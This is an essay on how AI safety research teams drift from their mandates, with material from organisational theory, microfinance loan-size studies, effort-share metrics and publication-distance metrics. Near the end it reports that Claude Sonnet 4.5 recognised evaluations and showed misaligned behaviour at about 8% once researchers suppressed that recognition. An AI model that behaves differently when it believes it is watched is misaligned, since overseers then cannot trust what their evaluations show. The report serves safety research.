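# Why staff in AI safety research organisations move away from the mandate: backlogs, research interests and retention promises

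## What a research mandate is and why organisations leave it

AI safety research is work on how people can build and use artificial intelligence without causing serious harm. Companies, charities, universities and governments usually hire researchers with a particular kind of this work in mind, but the researchers quite often end up doing something else.

In an invented example, an AI company hires eight researchers to do interpretability, which is research into what happens inside an AI model when it produces an output. They spend their first year on this work, finding out how a model stores certain facts, publishing two papers and writing software that other groups adopt. Early in the second year the company wants to release a new model, and the managers in charge of the launch need people to check whether it would help someone break into a computer network. The interpretability researchers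 know the model well, so they help for three weeks. Another release follows in the summer, with a longer list of checks, and another in the autumn. By December six of the eight spend most of their week testing models before release. Nobody decided that the team should give up interpretability, and the company website still describes it as the team's work.

Anyone who funds the team, runs it or is thinking of joining it needs a way to describe what happened, whether or not it was a failure. The tests may have caught something dangerous, and the papers the team never wrote may have been dull.

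A mandate is the research that founders set up an organisation or team to do, that funders pay it to do, or that its leaders have publicly committed it to. These can differ. If a grant agreement names one narrow project but the organisation promises on its website to make AI safe, much of any argument about drift will be over which document counts. Mission drift happens when an organisation's work moves away from its mandate without a reasoned decision to change the mandate. If leaders openly change the mandate and give their reasons, that is a revision. The new work may be good or bad in either case. The eight researchers' work counts as drift, however valuable their tests are, until someone with the authority to change the mandate does so and explains why.

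### Who does the research and who pays for it

Who holds that authority depends largely on who pays. Safety teams inside AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use the company's money, which comes from investors and customers, and its models and computers. Independent nonprofits, such as Redwood Research in California, rely mostly on philanthropic foundations and individual donors, and some also take paid work from companies or governments. In university groups, the university typically pays the professors, while research councils and foundations pay for many of the students and junior researchers, often through grants for named projects. Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, spend taxpayers' money under a ministry, so ministers can change their purpose.

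A research agenda is a line of work with its own questions and methods. Besides interpretability, the main ones in AI safety are these:

- Evaluations are tests of what an AI model can do and how it tends to behave, and companies want many of them done just before a release.
- Alignment research looks for ways to train a model so that it pursues the aims its developers intend, including ways for people to supervise work that they cannot easily check.
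- AI control researchers assume that a model might work against its operators, and design monitoring and restrictions that would limit the damage.
- Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on what it means for a system to have goals, make decisions and reason about itself.
- AI governance is research and advocacy on the laws, institutions and company rules that apply to AI.

Researchers can easily move between agendas. Someone who can read a model's internal activity can usually help test the model too, which is how the hypothetical team took on its other job.

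### Four events that people confuse

When people say a safety group has moved away from its research, they may mean that a researcher has changed topic, that a team has changed its portfolio (the share of its time it gives to each agenda), that the organisation has changed its mandate, or that staff have left.

Each can happen without the others. If two people on an interpretability project swap places with two people on an evaluations project in the same group, four researchers change topic but the portfolio stays the same. Hiring ten new evaluators would change the group's portfolio a great deal without any researcher changing topic. Leaders can also rewrite a mission statement without changing what staff work on. And if all eight of the invented researchers had resigned after their first year and the company had replaced them with eight more who did interpretability, turnover would have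 been total but there would have been no drift.

The only way to establish drift is to compare the portfolio with the mandate. Departures attract more attention because outsiders can see them. They can be informative, since people sometimes leave because they believe the employer has broken a promise about the work (organisation researchers call such beliefs about promises a psychological contract). But people also leave for money, for a partner's job or out of boredom. Nobody left the invented team, which is one reason nobody outside noticed anything.

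### How organisations come to leave a mandate

Most research on mission drift is about charities and social enterprises (businesses that exist to serve a social purpose), not AI organisations, and much of it is theoretical. *Understanding and combating mission drift in social enterprises* (Cornforth, 2014) draws on existing theories and other people's studies, and names two sources of the pressure to drift.

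One reason organisations leave their mandate is that they depend on a single outside party for most of their money, or for something else they cannot make themselves. Managers who cannot do without that supplier start to put its wants first, and over time they hire people who are good at meeting them. This can happen even if the supplier never makes a threat. A safety team inside a company depends on its parent for salaries, for access to the models and for compute, which is the processor time needed to train, run and study them. If a launch manager asks that team for three weeks of help, it is hard to refuse, even when the request is a favour between colleagues. A nonprofit that relies on one large foundation is in a similar position.

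Cornforth's other source of drift is conflict between institutional environments, each with its own idea of what a proper organisation does. A social enterprise has to look like a sound business to its bank and a sincere charity to its donors. The interpretability team answers to academic reviewers, who reward new findings, and to a product organisation, where people want the tests finished by the launch date. Both standards are reasonable, but they compete for the team's time, and the product organisation has deadlines.

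Cornforth considered governance rules an important but insufficient safeguard, because managers also have to handle the tension day to day. They can put the competing activities into separate parts of the organisation. Or they can keep them together and choose and train staff carefully, strike compromises, or practise "selective coupling", which means adopting some practices intact from each side.

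Sociologists had described another route decades earlier. In a 1940 essay on bureaucracy, Robert Merton wrote about officials who follow rules so faithfully that following them becomes the aim, whatever the rules were for. This is called goal displacement. Philip Selznick documented a case in detail in his 1949 field study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American federal agency that built dams and promoted farming. The agency won local support by giving established farming interests a say in its programme, then changed the programme to suit them as keeping that support became a goal in itself.

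Goal displacement matters for research teams partly because it can happen without any visible change of agenda. The invented team's tests were meant to find out whether a model was dangerous, but after a year of launches, everyone tracks whether the list of tests is complete. If the same eight people had stayed with interpretability, they might have displaced their goal just as thoroughly by choosing whatever problems make for quick papers. Their time sheets would still have shown them working within the mandate.

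Both accounts assume that somebody wants the new activity. *From mission drift to practice drift* (Bruder, 2025) describes a different process, called practice drift, which grows out of tensions in everyday work and is unintended, unnoticed and unwanted by the people in the organisation. The article is also conceptual. It distinguishes drift caused by economic pressure from drift caused by the mission itself, and it allows for drift that leaves the mission unaffected. Mission-driven drift seems likely in a safety team, because people who joined to prevent harm will find it hard to turn down a test that might prevent some this month.

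There is some evidence, from one firm, that an organisation's practice can change in this way without its leaders noticing. *Strategic Practice Drift* (Stjerne, Geraldi and Wenzel, 2022) follows a financial services company from the inside, where a more transparent way of making strategy, with more people taking part, entered the process without top managers' knowledge. The shift was gradual and only partly noticed. Staff made room for the new habits and then came to treat them as legitimate. *Under the radar*, a theoretical article on what it calls institutional drift, describes a mechanism that would fit. Two people who deal with each other tolerate a small departure from normal practice, and enough of these departures transform the practice without anyone having planned it. Three weeks of help with a launch is a departure of this kind.

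"Unwanted" is the part of Bruder's account most worth questioning in a particular case. *Nonprofit Organizations Becoming Business-Like* (Maier, Meyer and Steinbereithner, 2014) reviews 599 works on a related subject, the spread of business methods and goals among nonprofits. Scholars trace this spread to causes outside nonprofits, causes inside them, and the ways they respond to outside conditions. Some of the people who push for change are professionals who stand to gain from standards that require staff like themselves. Similarly, if a safety group hires four evaluations specialists, they could sincerely come to see more and more that needs evaluating. Anyone investigating a drifting team therefore has to ask whether someone gained from the drift, because people who gained will defend it, whereas telling people about the drift may be enough to stop it if nobody did. The review is less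 useful for judging how common such internal causes are, because most of the studies that measured organisational characteristics used them only as control variables when testing other explanations.

### Drift as damage and drift as adaptation

*Anchors Aweigh* (Grimes, Williams and Zhao, 2019) starts from a disagreement among organisation scholars about whether leaving a mandate is a problem. Those who study organisational identity expect damage when an organisation acts out of character, because its supporters stop believing what it claims about itself, while those who study adaptation expect damage when it fails to change. For example, Blockbuster, the American video rental chain, stuck to renting films from shops and opened an online DVD service only in 2004, seven years after Netflix was founded.

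Grimes and colleagues dealt with the conflict by defining mission drift as a discontinuity that outsiders perceive between what an organisation does and what they took to be central and distinctive about it. Outsiders then judge whether the organisation is authentic, meaning true to what it has claimed to be, and whether it is responsive to its surroundings. These judgements can vary independently, so outsiders may see the same move as both a betrayal and a sensible response.

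The theory holds that people in and around any organisation have several values, which change and sometimes clash. The more numerous, changeable and conflicting these values are, the more likely the organisation is to act in ways that do not fit its past. How it does so depends on how well its leaders pay attention. Attentive leaders notice the competing demands and coordinate a response. If leaders are inattentive, members each work out their own response, and these small decisions can build on one another. Grimes and colleagues cite a study of a church where such decisions accumulated until the congregation had departed radically from its old ways.

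Grimes and colleagues proposed a U-shaped relation between leaders' freedom to allocate resources and change in the core of an organisation's work. Leaders with very little freedom follow whoever pays. Leaders with a great deal of it can indulge pet projects and loosely disciplined experiments, as when America Online used its soaring share price at the turn of the century to buy Time Warner for $165 billion. When an organisation has about the resources its work requires, changes tend to stay peripheral. If this is right, a large unrestricted grant frees a nonprofit from having to follow its funders but exposes it to drift towards its leaders' pet projects.

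Audiences forgive a departure more readily when it looks coordinated, because it then seems a deliberate extension of what the organisation was already doing. Google moved from search into robotics, health and biotechnology this way, and Larry Page eventually suggested that the company had outgrown its mission statement. By contrast, General Motors let its brands change separately, until some Chevrolets cost more than Cadillacs while others competed with the group's cheapest cars, and buyers no longer knew what each brand stood for. Changes to the core of an organisation's work also look more responsive than minor changes at the edges.

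The theory predicts that outsiders who learned of the eight researchers' change would think the team responsive, because the change affected the core of its work, but also inauthentic, because nobody coordinated it. More outsiders would have accepted the same change as a natural extension if the company's head of research had announced it in January and given reasons.

The paper puts forward propositions but does not test them. Its examples are famous companies whose fate was already well known when they were chosen, so Blockbuster's caution looks foolish partly because Netflix won. To find out whether a group still does the research it exists to do, it is better to look at what its staff work on than at what an audience believes. A team working on unreleased models inside a company can abandon its mandate without outsiders noticing, and a skilful announcement can make abandonment look like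 strategy.

### The dispute over loan sizes in microfinance

There are many theories of drift but few measurements of it. The richest come from microfinance, the business of lending very small sums to poor people whom ordinary banks do not serve. Microfinance began in the 1970s as a charitable activity funded by donors. As some lenders became profitable and several turned into banks, critics accused them of abandoning the poor. These critics included Muhammad Yunus, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for this kind of lending.

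Researchers could check the accusation by looking at loan sizes. Poor people borrow less than richer people, so if a lender's average loan rises, the lender has probably moved towards richer clients. Researchers collected the figures lenders publish and worked out the averages, but disagreed for years about what they had found.

CGAP, a donor group that promotes microfinance, surveyed about 200 lenders in Latin America for *Commercialization and Mission Drift* (2001). Clients of regulated lenders, which included banks and charities that had become banks, owed $803 on average, compared with $322 for clients of unregulated charities. *Commercialization and Mission Drift* argued that this gap need not be a sign of drift, for reasons that apply well beyond lending.

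The older charities, many of which later took out banking licences, had set out to create jobs in small urban businesses and had never promised to reach the poorest. Many of the newer charities had set out to find extremely poor women. The two groups could therefore differ in loan size without either having drifted from its original aim. These lenders also start each client on a loan well below what the client could repay and increase it with every round. As clients stay on and their businesses grow, the average loan can double or triple even though the lender is serving the same people.

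To check for drift, the paper compared nine lenders' average loans in 1990 and 1999, each as a share of national income per head. At six, the average had less than tripled. It had grown sevenfold at BancoAdemi in the Dominican Republic and nearly fourteenfold at Finamérica in Colombia, and the paper accepted that both had moved up-market, Finamérica to survive a bankruptcy. It passed over BancoSol in Bolivia, the best-known charity to have become a bank, where the average had grown 4.4 times, more than the doubling or tripling the paper had called natural. The paper's general argument still holds, but its conclusion that there was no compelling case for drift is stronger than its figures justify.

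Mersland and Strøm (2010) had better data for *Microfinance mission drift*. Rating agencies had gathered the figures on site from 379 lenders in 74 countries, covering 1998 to 2008. The paper found no general rise in loan size. The average loan was smaller in 2007 than in 1999, although income per head in developing countries nearly doubled over roughly that period. Group loans and rural lending, both signs of attention to the poor, had increased. Only the lenders' stated preference for women had weakened.

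They also explained why a lender might drift, with a standard model of how a bank makes money. Rearranged, and leaving out some detail, it comes to this:

average loan = (profit per client + running costs per client + an allowance for risk − earnings on deposits per client) ÷ margin on loans

The margin is the difference between the interest rate the lender charges and the rate at which banks lend to one another. In a made-up example with a 20% margin, a lender that spends $30 a year serving each client needs an average loan of $150 to break even, ignoring deposits and risk. If it spends $60, it needs an average loan of $300. A lender can therefore leave its poorest clients because it is inefficient, even if it isn't greedy. In the data, a rise of one standard deviation in profit per client went with an estimated 54% increase in loan size, and the same rise in cost per client went with an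 estimated 85% increase.

The sample may be unrepresentative because its lenders had agreed to be rated mainly to attract outside funding. An industry average also hides differences between lenders, so some could have drifted while others moved towards the poor.

Six years later Mersland worked with D'Espallier, Goedecke and others on *From NGOs to banks* (2016), which followed only lenders that had converted from charities into companies with shareholders, 66 in all. The team used each lender's years as a charity to predict how it would have developed without the conversion, and compared the prediction with what happened. Interest rates fell by 5.9 percentage points on average, of which they attributed 3.9 to the conversion. The average loan rose from $566 to $1,368, according to a report in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. The team concluded that they could not rule out mission drift,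 and listed three earlier studies of converted lenders, all of which had found larger loans.

This is consistent with the 2010 result, because an industry can stay where it is while the minority of lenders that take on shareholders move. Some of the jump to $1,368 for those 66 might also have happened without conversion. In the same study, running costs fell by almost ten percentage points after conversion, but only about one of those points could be attributed to the conversion itself. Asked about the larger loans, Mersland said the lenders might have moved up-market, or might at last have had enough funding to lend the same customers what they needed.

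Szafarz and Armendáriz (2009), in *Microfinance mission drift*, had argued that existing studies were not enough to choose between readings of this sort. Their paper is theoretical, and the main difficulty it identifies is cross-subsidy. A lender may make large loans to better-off clients to pay for small loans to poor ones, which raises both its average loan size and the number of poor people it can serve. They added that a lender can also look as if it has drifted because its region has few very poor people to lend to.

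Mistaking a measure for the thing it measures can do harm. Cozarenco and Szafarz (2020), in *The Regulation of Prosocial Lending*, predicted from theory and then confirmed with data that regulatory ceilings on the size of microloans lead to mission drift. One possible reason is cross-subsidy, since a lender that may not make large loans loses the income that paid for its small ones.

The invented safety team could raise all of these defences. It might say that its mandate was always wider than interpretability, that the tests are what interpretability becomes once the methods work, or that helping with launches earns the goodwill and compute that sustain the remaining research. This last defence, cross-subsidy, may be true. A funder can check it by asking how much interpretability research the goodwill has supported so far.

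### From lenders to research teams

One microfinance study is closer to research work than the others because it looks at individual employees. Beisland, D'espallier and Mersland (2019), in *The Commercialization of the Microfinance Industry*, examined credit officers, the staff who find clients and arrange their loans. More experienced officers made fewer small loans and lent less to young people and to people with disabilities. Interviews and other qualitative evidence suggested that the officers saw these clients as risky and wanted to use their own time efficiently. Pay schemes appeared to reinforce the pattern. Drift that shows up in a lender's accounts may therefore begin with staff who have learned which parts of the job they find tiresome. This is a correlation, and it does not mean that every long-serving employee will drift. Mersland, introducing a later study of employees at such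 lenders, reported that the staff with the longest tenure felt the conflict between social and financial aims least.

Researchers have a similar freedom to credit officers, because a manager cannot easily tell from outside whether a researcher has picked the problem that matters or one that is quick to finish. Safety research also resembles charity work, because the people it is meant to benefit, in this case more or less everyone, are not the ones who fund it. If a bakery stops baking bread, its customers complain the same morning, but the public has no similar way of telling an interpretability team that it has stopped doing interpretability.

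The differences are large, though, and limit what anyone can borrow from this literature. Researchers could compare loans across 74 countries because loans are measured in dollars, but research has no such unit, and two projects under the same heading may differ a hundredfold in effort. The percentages from microfinance therefore can't be used to estimate how fast or how far safety teams move. The mechanisms are still useful as a list of possible causes: a dominant payer, rival standards of good work, a means that has become an aim, small favours that add up, and staff who avoid the tedious parts of the work.

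A research mandate in AI safety can also become outdated faster than a lending mandate. A lender that promised in 1990 to serve the poor could still find poor people to serve in 2008. AI models change within months, and a research agenda can become obsolete because the systems it dealt with are gone or because someone has solved the problem. The case for adaptation is therefore stronger in AI safety than in lending, and a team's departure from its founders' plans is weaker evidence that something has gone wrong.

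A safety team inside a company also lacks much of what Cornforth's governance safeguards depend on. A charity has a board whose members are responsible for its purpose and can hold a director to account. The eight interpretability researchers have a line manager, and the people who could send them back to interpretability may be the same people who need the tests. Findings about charities probably apply better to nonprofits and government institutes, which are more like the organisations in the studies.

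## Measuring how far the work has moved

Microfinance researchers argued for years about what a rising average loan meant, but they had the loan data. A research organisation has no comparable figure and has to produce one. Researchers' time is the closest thing to a common unit, since the organisation pays for all of it and everyone has about the same amount.

First, someone writes down the share of effort the mandate assigns to each research agenda. The organisation then records how much staff time and compute each agenda received, and compares this with the mandate. Finally, it works out whether the gap came from staff turnover or from the same people changing what they work on.

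### Turning a mandate into shares of effort

Few mandates are stated as percentages, so a funder and a director may have to agree that a grant for interpretability means spending, say, at least 60% of research time on it. They should agree on this before anyone looks at the records, because afterwards it is easy to remember the mandate as whatever the team did. If the grant agreement and the website set out different mandates, they can calculate how far the work has moved from each.

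The unit for time is the person-month, one person's full-time work for a month. Each researcher can divide the past month among the agendas, to the nearest tenth, in a couple of minutes, so detailed time sheets aren't necessary. Job titles are a poor substitute. If six of the eight interpretability researchers in the earlier example spent four days a week on pre-release tests, the team would have moved 60% of its time away from interpretability without any change in job titles.

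Take another invented organisation, with ten researchers whose split at the start of the year matches the mandate exactly.

| Agenda | Researchers at the start | Researchers a year later | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 6 | 3 | −0.30 |
| Evaluations | 3 | 6 | +0.30 |
| AI governance | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The distance between the mandate and the work is half the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs:

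distance = ½ × (0.30 + 0.30 + 0) = 0.30

The sum is halved because each month that leaves one agenda is added to another and would otherwise be counted twice. The distance runs from 0, where the work matches the mandate, to 1, where the two have nothing in common. Ten people work 120 person-months in a year, so in a full year at the new split, 36 person-months that the mandate had assigned to interpretability go to evaluations. The total would be lower in the year of the change, at 18 person-months if all three posts moved at the end of June.

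The measured distance depends on the list of agendas. Merging interpretability and evaluations into "technical safety" would put nine researchers in that category at both the start and the end, giving a distance of zero. Finer categories can only raise the distance or leave it unchanged, so the list has to be fixed in advance and kept the same from year to year.

The same formula works for compute, but the result can be quite different from the one for people. Suppose the mandate gave interpretability 70% of the team's processor hours, but it received 20% and evaluations took the rest. The distance in compute is then 0.50, against 0.30 in people, and the three remaining interpretability researchers may be unable to run the experiments they were hired for. Compute shares don't show how much work goes into agent foundations or AI governance, because both need very little compute.

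### Turnover or switching

In the example, two interpretability researchers left and the organisation replaced them with evaluations specialists, while a third stayed and switched agendas. Turnover therefore accounts for 24 of the 36 person-months that moved, and switching accounts for the other 12. To calculate this split, a manager needs a list of names with each person's agenda at both dates.

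Explaining the two parts means asking different people. Whoever chose to advertise for evaluators when the interpretability researchers left can explain why. A researcher's switch to other work may have come from the researcher, a manager or a series of small favours that neither of them thought of as a decision.

Hiring alone can increase the distance. If the original ten had all stayed put and the organisation had hired ten more evaluators, the split would be 6, 13 and 1, and the distance 0.35. That is more than in the first case, although nobody has left interpretability. A funder who paid for six interpretability researchers still has them, but a funder who was promised an organisation devoted mainly to interpretability no longer has one. It therefore helps to record the number of people in each area as well as the shares.

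Staff who know that someone is checking the figures can also relabel their projects to fit the mandate, and sometimes the new label will be defensible. Arb Research, a consultancy that surveys technical AI safety once a year, lists an agenda called *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), in which researchers apply lightweight interpretability tools directly to safety problems such as detecting a model's hidden goals. A researcher who does this the week before a launch is doing both interpretability and an evaluation. The organisation can limit the effect of relabelling by having someone outside the team sort short project descriptions, without being told which agenda the mandate favours, and by sorting last year's projects again under the same definitions. This will still miss work that researchers leave out of their descriptions.

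### Comparing a team with its field

A director whose team has moved will often say that the whole field has moved. The best published test of this claim comes from *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), a study of whether AI safety research deals with harm to Black communities. Silva and Oduro classified 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025, and found that none of the safety papers named Black communities in its abstract. An appendix breaks the safety papers down by agenda and year.

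A language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, sorted the papers using their titles and abstracts. It first put each paper into one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explanation of narrower systems, or general machine learning. It was instructed to keep a paper as ethics or safety when in doubt, and it classed 3,172 as safety. A second version of the model then reread these with a much longer prompt, rated how central safety was to each and dropped those where it was a minor point, which left 2,182. Each of these was given a main subject from a list of 19, which Silva had adapted from published research agendas and arranged in seven groups.

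Work on interpreting and understanding models fell from 55.9% of the safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, and agent foundations fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. The combined share of the groups that cover attacking, restricting and testing models rose from 18% to 60%. If we treat the remaining groups as one, the formula from the ten-person example gives a distance of about 0.42 between the field's 2020 and 2025 papers.

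The percentages for 2020 are based on only 34 papers, so each paper accounts for about three percentage points. They correspond to 19 papers on interpretability and 6 on agent foundations. Silva flagged the shares as unstable in any year with fewer than 50 papers. If the 34 are treated as a random draw from what researchers might have published that year, the usual 95% interval for interpretability runs from about 40% to 71%. Even the bottom of that range is above the 2025 figure, so the fall in share is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

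Although interpretability's share of safety papers fell, the number of interpretability papers grew roughly 22-fold in five years, to about 417 in 2025 (32.5% of 1,282 safety papers). Even agent foundations, whose share had almost disappeared, went from six papers to about eight. A director who cut interpretability from six researchers to three and said that everyone was leaving it would be misreading these figures, since the share fell because other agendas grew faster. The reasons some researchers have given for leaving interpretability need to be weighed separately.

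To test how far a language model's sorting can be trusted, Silva ran a sample of the papers through a second model from another developer. The two models agreed on the subject group for 85% of papers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83. (Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.) They agreed less on which papers were really about safety, where kappa was 0.46. One of the study's authors reviewed 34 papers on which the models disagreed about this and sided with the first model on 29. That check can't catch papers that both models got wrong.

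The definition of safety matters more than these errors. Roytburg and Miller had earlier classified papers from many of the same conferences using a broader definition, which included work on making ordinary systems robust. Of the 1,882 matched papers they had called safety, the first stage of the new study classified only 27% as safety. A different definition changes the total number of safety papers, and therefore every agenda's share.

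Conference papers are also a poor record of evaluations. The study left out workshops, journals, preprints, company reports, and the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where people who build tests often publish. It found 11 papers on tests for dangerous capabilities and two on AI control in six years. *Evals* (2025), a page of Arb Research's survey, lists 34 papers on capability evaluations and another 13 on tests of how well a model can act on its own. A safety team that spends its year testing unreleased models inside a company may publish nothing, so the comparison would leave out all of its work.

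### Estimates of staff by agenda

Counting people avoids some of these problems. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety* estimates the number of full-time equivalents working on individual agendas, counting two half-time researchers as one. For the 2025 edition, its compilers went through a year of alignment papers, forum posts and tweets. They estimated that more than 500 people "in some sense" work on iterative alignment (adjusting a model's behaviour by further training on its outputs).

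The qualification matters because most of those people work on the teams that prepare companies' models for release. Whether to count them as safety staff or product staff is a judgement, and it could affect the figures more than any change in the smaller agendas.

The estimates for small groups are also coarse. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* put one agent foundations group at 1 to 10 full-time equivalents, and a reply on behalf of the group corrected this to 2, averaged over the year. A group of two could grow fivefold and stay within that range. The compilers spent about two hours on each entry in 2025, used only public information and acknowledged that they mostly captured work that is easy to write up as a paper. They also left out policy, so the survey can't be used to study AI governance.

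A separate headcount, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, is consistent with the conference papers. Among technical safety organisations, it found the most staff in experimental work such as language model alignment, robustness and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). The 2025 headcount and the survey can both show a team roughly where other people are working, but neither is precise enough to show whether a particular team has moved faster than its peers over a year.

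Job advertisements might show movement earlier than papers do, but they are hard to sort. A job building testing software could be safety, security or product work, and the advertisement doesn't show whether anyone was hired. An organisation's own vacancies are more useful, because its managers know who left each post and what that person worked on.

### The pivot penalty

Effort shares count every switch alike. An interpretability researcher who starts using the same tools to test models has moved much less than one who starts drafting legislation, but each adds the same amount to the distance. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, published in Nature, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how far individual researchers move from their earlier work and what happens to the influence of their work when they do. The main analysis covered 25.8 million scientific papers and 1.7 million American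 patents, according to Nature Asia.

An earlier version, Hill, Yin and colleagues' *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (2024), with slightly different counts, sets out the method. For each new paper, the team listed the journals in its references and how often each appeared. They made the same list for everything the author had written in the previous three years, and compared the two:

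distance = 1 − (A · B) ÷ (|A| × |B|)

A and B are the two lists. A · B is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, and |A| is the square root of the sum of A's squared entries. The distance is 0 if the new paper draws on journals in the same proportions as before and 1 if it draws on none of the old ones. For patents, the lists use technology codes instead of journals.

Suppose a researcher used to take 80% of references from journal X and 20% from journal Y, and in a new paper reverses the proportions. A is (0.8, 0.2) and B is (0.2, 0.8).

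- A · B = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32
- |A| × |B| = √0.68 × √0.68 = 0.68
- distance = 1 − 0.32 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 0.53

That seems drastic, but the median 2020 paper unrelated to COVID-19 scored 0.60. The effort-share formula would give 0.60 for the same reversal, so results from the two measures aren't comparable.

The team called a paper a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work, 7.4% were hits, compared with 2.2% of those furthest away. Part of the gap arises because people who move a lot differ from people who don't. Among a single researcher's papers, the closest were 2.1 percentage points more likely to be hits and the furthest 1.8 points less likely. The hit rate fell with distance in 93% of scientific fields, and the decline has become steeper over five decades. For patents, the hit rate fell from 8.0% for the closest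 to 3.8% for the furthest. The furthest patents were also worth 29% less than the closest, judging by how the owner's share price moved when the patent was issued.

One explanation is that readers don't know the newcomer. Hill and colleagues found that the penalty was about 28% less steep when a researcher published in the same journal, so an unfamiliar audience seems to account for some of it. They also found that papers far from an author's previous work combined sources in unusual ways but made little use of well-established combinations. That fits the simpler explanation that people new to an area don't yet know it well.

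Researchers may choose to move because their work is already going badly. To get round this, the team compared people who had cited a paper that was later retracted with people who had cited another paper from the same journal and year. After the retraction, the first group moved 2.5 percentage points further and their hit rate fell by 0.4 points. Among those who had cited the retracted paper repeatedly, the figures were 3.7 and 0.7. This is better evidence that moving itself does harm, but it isn't conclusive, because losing a result they had built on could hurt researchers' next papers even if they didn't move.

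COVID-19 offered a test in the other direction, because it pulled people towards a subject that nobody had studied before. By May 2020 it accounted for 4.5% of new scientific papers. The median distance for COVID-19 papers was 0.82. These papers had had little time to collect citations, so the team scored each by how often its journal had published hits. COVID-19 papers scored higher on average than other papers, but their scores fell the further their authors had moved from their earlier work. The 45% of COVID-19 papers that lay furthest from their authors' earlier work had a lower average score than papers on other subjects whose authors had moved no more than the median distance. Larger teams and new co-authors were associated with better results but did not remove the penalty, which appeared with and without grant funding.

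The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research, obtained one evaluation of the preprint, which Kao and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, summarised. The evaluator praised the data and raised four concerns:

- the study had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough;
- the rewards of a move might come later;
- journals' preferences might have changed over time;
- the measure used journals where fields might have been better.

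Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis with broader field codes and different periods for counting citations, and got similar results, which answers much of the last concern and part of the second. They did not follow people who moved and then stayed in the new area, and named this as a question for future work. It may be the main question for a manager, because a researcher's first evaluations paper could be weak and the fifth very good. The concern about benefits also stands, because a moderately cited paper on an urgent problem may be worth more than a highly cited paper on a stale one.

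Changing fields seems to be hard even for people early in their careers. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found a penalty among people applying for doctoral places in a new discipline, before they had much expertise or reputation to lose. The penalty was about three quarters smaller for applicants with a referee who had published in the target discipline, although the evidence for this was only suggestive. Applicants who switched and got in were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work.

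The evidence closest to AI safety partly contradicts the idea that moving to new work carries a penalty. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) followed 5,359 scientists who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in the decade before 2013, when deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks) began to displace older statistical methods. It scored how similar in meaning each year's papers were to the scientist's earlier ones, from 0 to 100. After 2013, ten extra points of similarity were associated with about 0.3 more papers a year at those conferences, but a citation rank about two percentile points lower. Before 2013, similarity had no clear link with citations. The later link is modest, and because the scientists chose whether to adapt, it can't show what would have happened to those who stayed put if they had adapted. It suggests that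 the penalty for moving can shrink or reverse when a field's methods are being replaced, which fairly describes AI in most recent years.

The journal-based distance would also work badly inside an AI safety team. Interpretability and evaluations researchers cite many of the same conferences, so someone could change agenda completely and still score close to zero. Comparing the texts themselves, as Bao and colleagues did, is more likely to detect the change, provided the researcher has published something.

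## Deciding whether a change of agenda is drift or a sound revision

Counting person-months can show that a team has moved, but not whether it should have. To judge that, a funder or director has to find out how the team came to leave its old agenda. Five questions cover most of the ground:

1. Did the team give its reason before it moved?
2. What evidence had changed?
3. If that evidence had come out the opposite way, would the team have stayed?
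4. Who made the decision?
5. What happens to the work the team is leaving?

A known decision-maker and a reason with a date are enough to show that a change was a revision and not drift. But a director can openly announce that a team is dropping interpretability for a reason that turns out to be silly, so whether the revision is sound depends mostly on the evidence.

The date when a team recorded its reason for a change matters because reasons are easy to come up with afterwards. A team that has spent six months testing models will have plenty to say about why testing is important. The most convincing record is a condition written down in advance, such as a promise to stop work on a method if it can't find a deliberately planted fault in a model by June.

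To tell whether a team's stated reason caused its move, it helps to ask whether the team would have moved after the opposite result. If a team had a 90% chance of leaving interpretability after a failed experiment and an 85% chance after a successful one, the experiment made almost no difference and something else caused the move, perhaps a launch manager who needed testers. If the chances were 90% and 10%, the experiment was the reason. Nobody can measure these chances, but an investigator can check whether the team predicted the result beforehand and whether it holds the new agenda to the same standard. A team that gives up interpretability because two years of it made no model safer should be ready to give up evaluations on the same grounds.

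A mistaken change of agenda does less harm if another group takes over the code and the half-finished experiments, because the field can then recover fairly easily. It probably can't recover so easily if the team was one of two in the world doing the work.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the computations that a model carries out internally. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had hoped to reverse-engineer a model almost completely, but in December 2025 it announced that it had given up that goal. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, explained the decision the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

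Much of the evidence came from the team's own work on sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many components in the hope that each will match one concept. For the first half of 2024 the researchers tried to improve a score for how well the components reconstructed the original activity, and Nanda doubted that they had learned much from it. They then asked what they could use the technique for. It worked well for generating hypotheses when they had no idea what was happening inside a model, but much simpler methods beat it when they already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. The team had also predicted that a detector built from these components would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this proved largely false.

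Nanda's other main example came from Anthropic, whose tests for misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 found none. The model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity on a prompt about being in a test with its activity on a prompt about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference. The model then seemed to stop treating the tests as tests, and misaligned behaviour appeared at a rate of roughly 8%. In Nanda's view, this single subtraction was enough, and years of work towards complete understanding had contributed nothing to the result.

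The team now begins with problems that it thinks must be solved for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work) to go well. It keeps those that suit interpretability researchers and that it can study in today's models. Each project needs a proxy task, which has an objective result and stands in for the real goal. Researchers may follow their curiosity, but they aim to check after two weeks whether it has led to anything.

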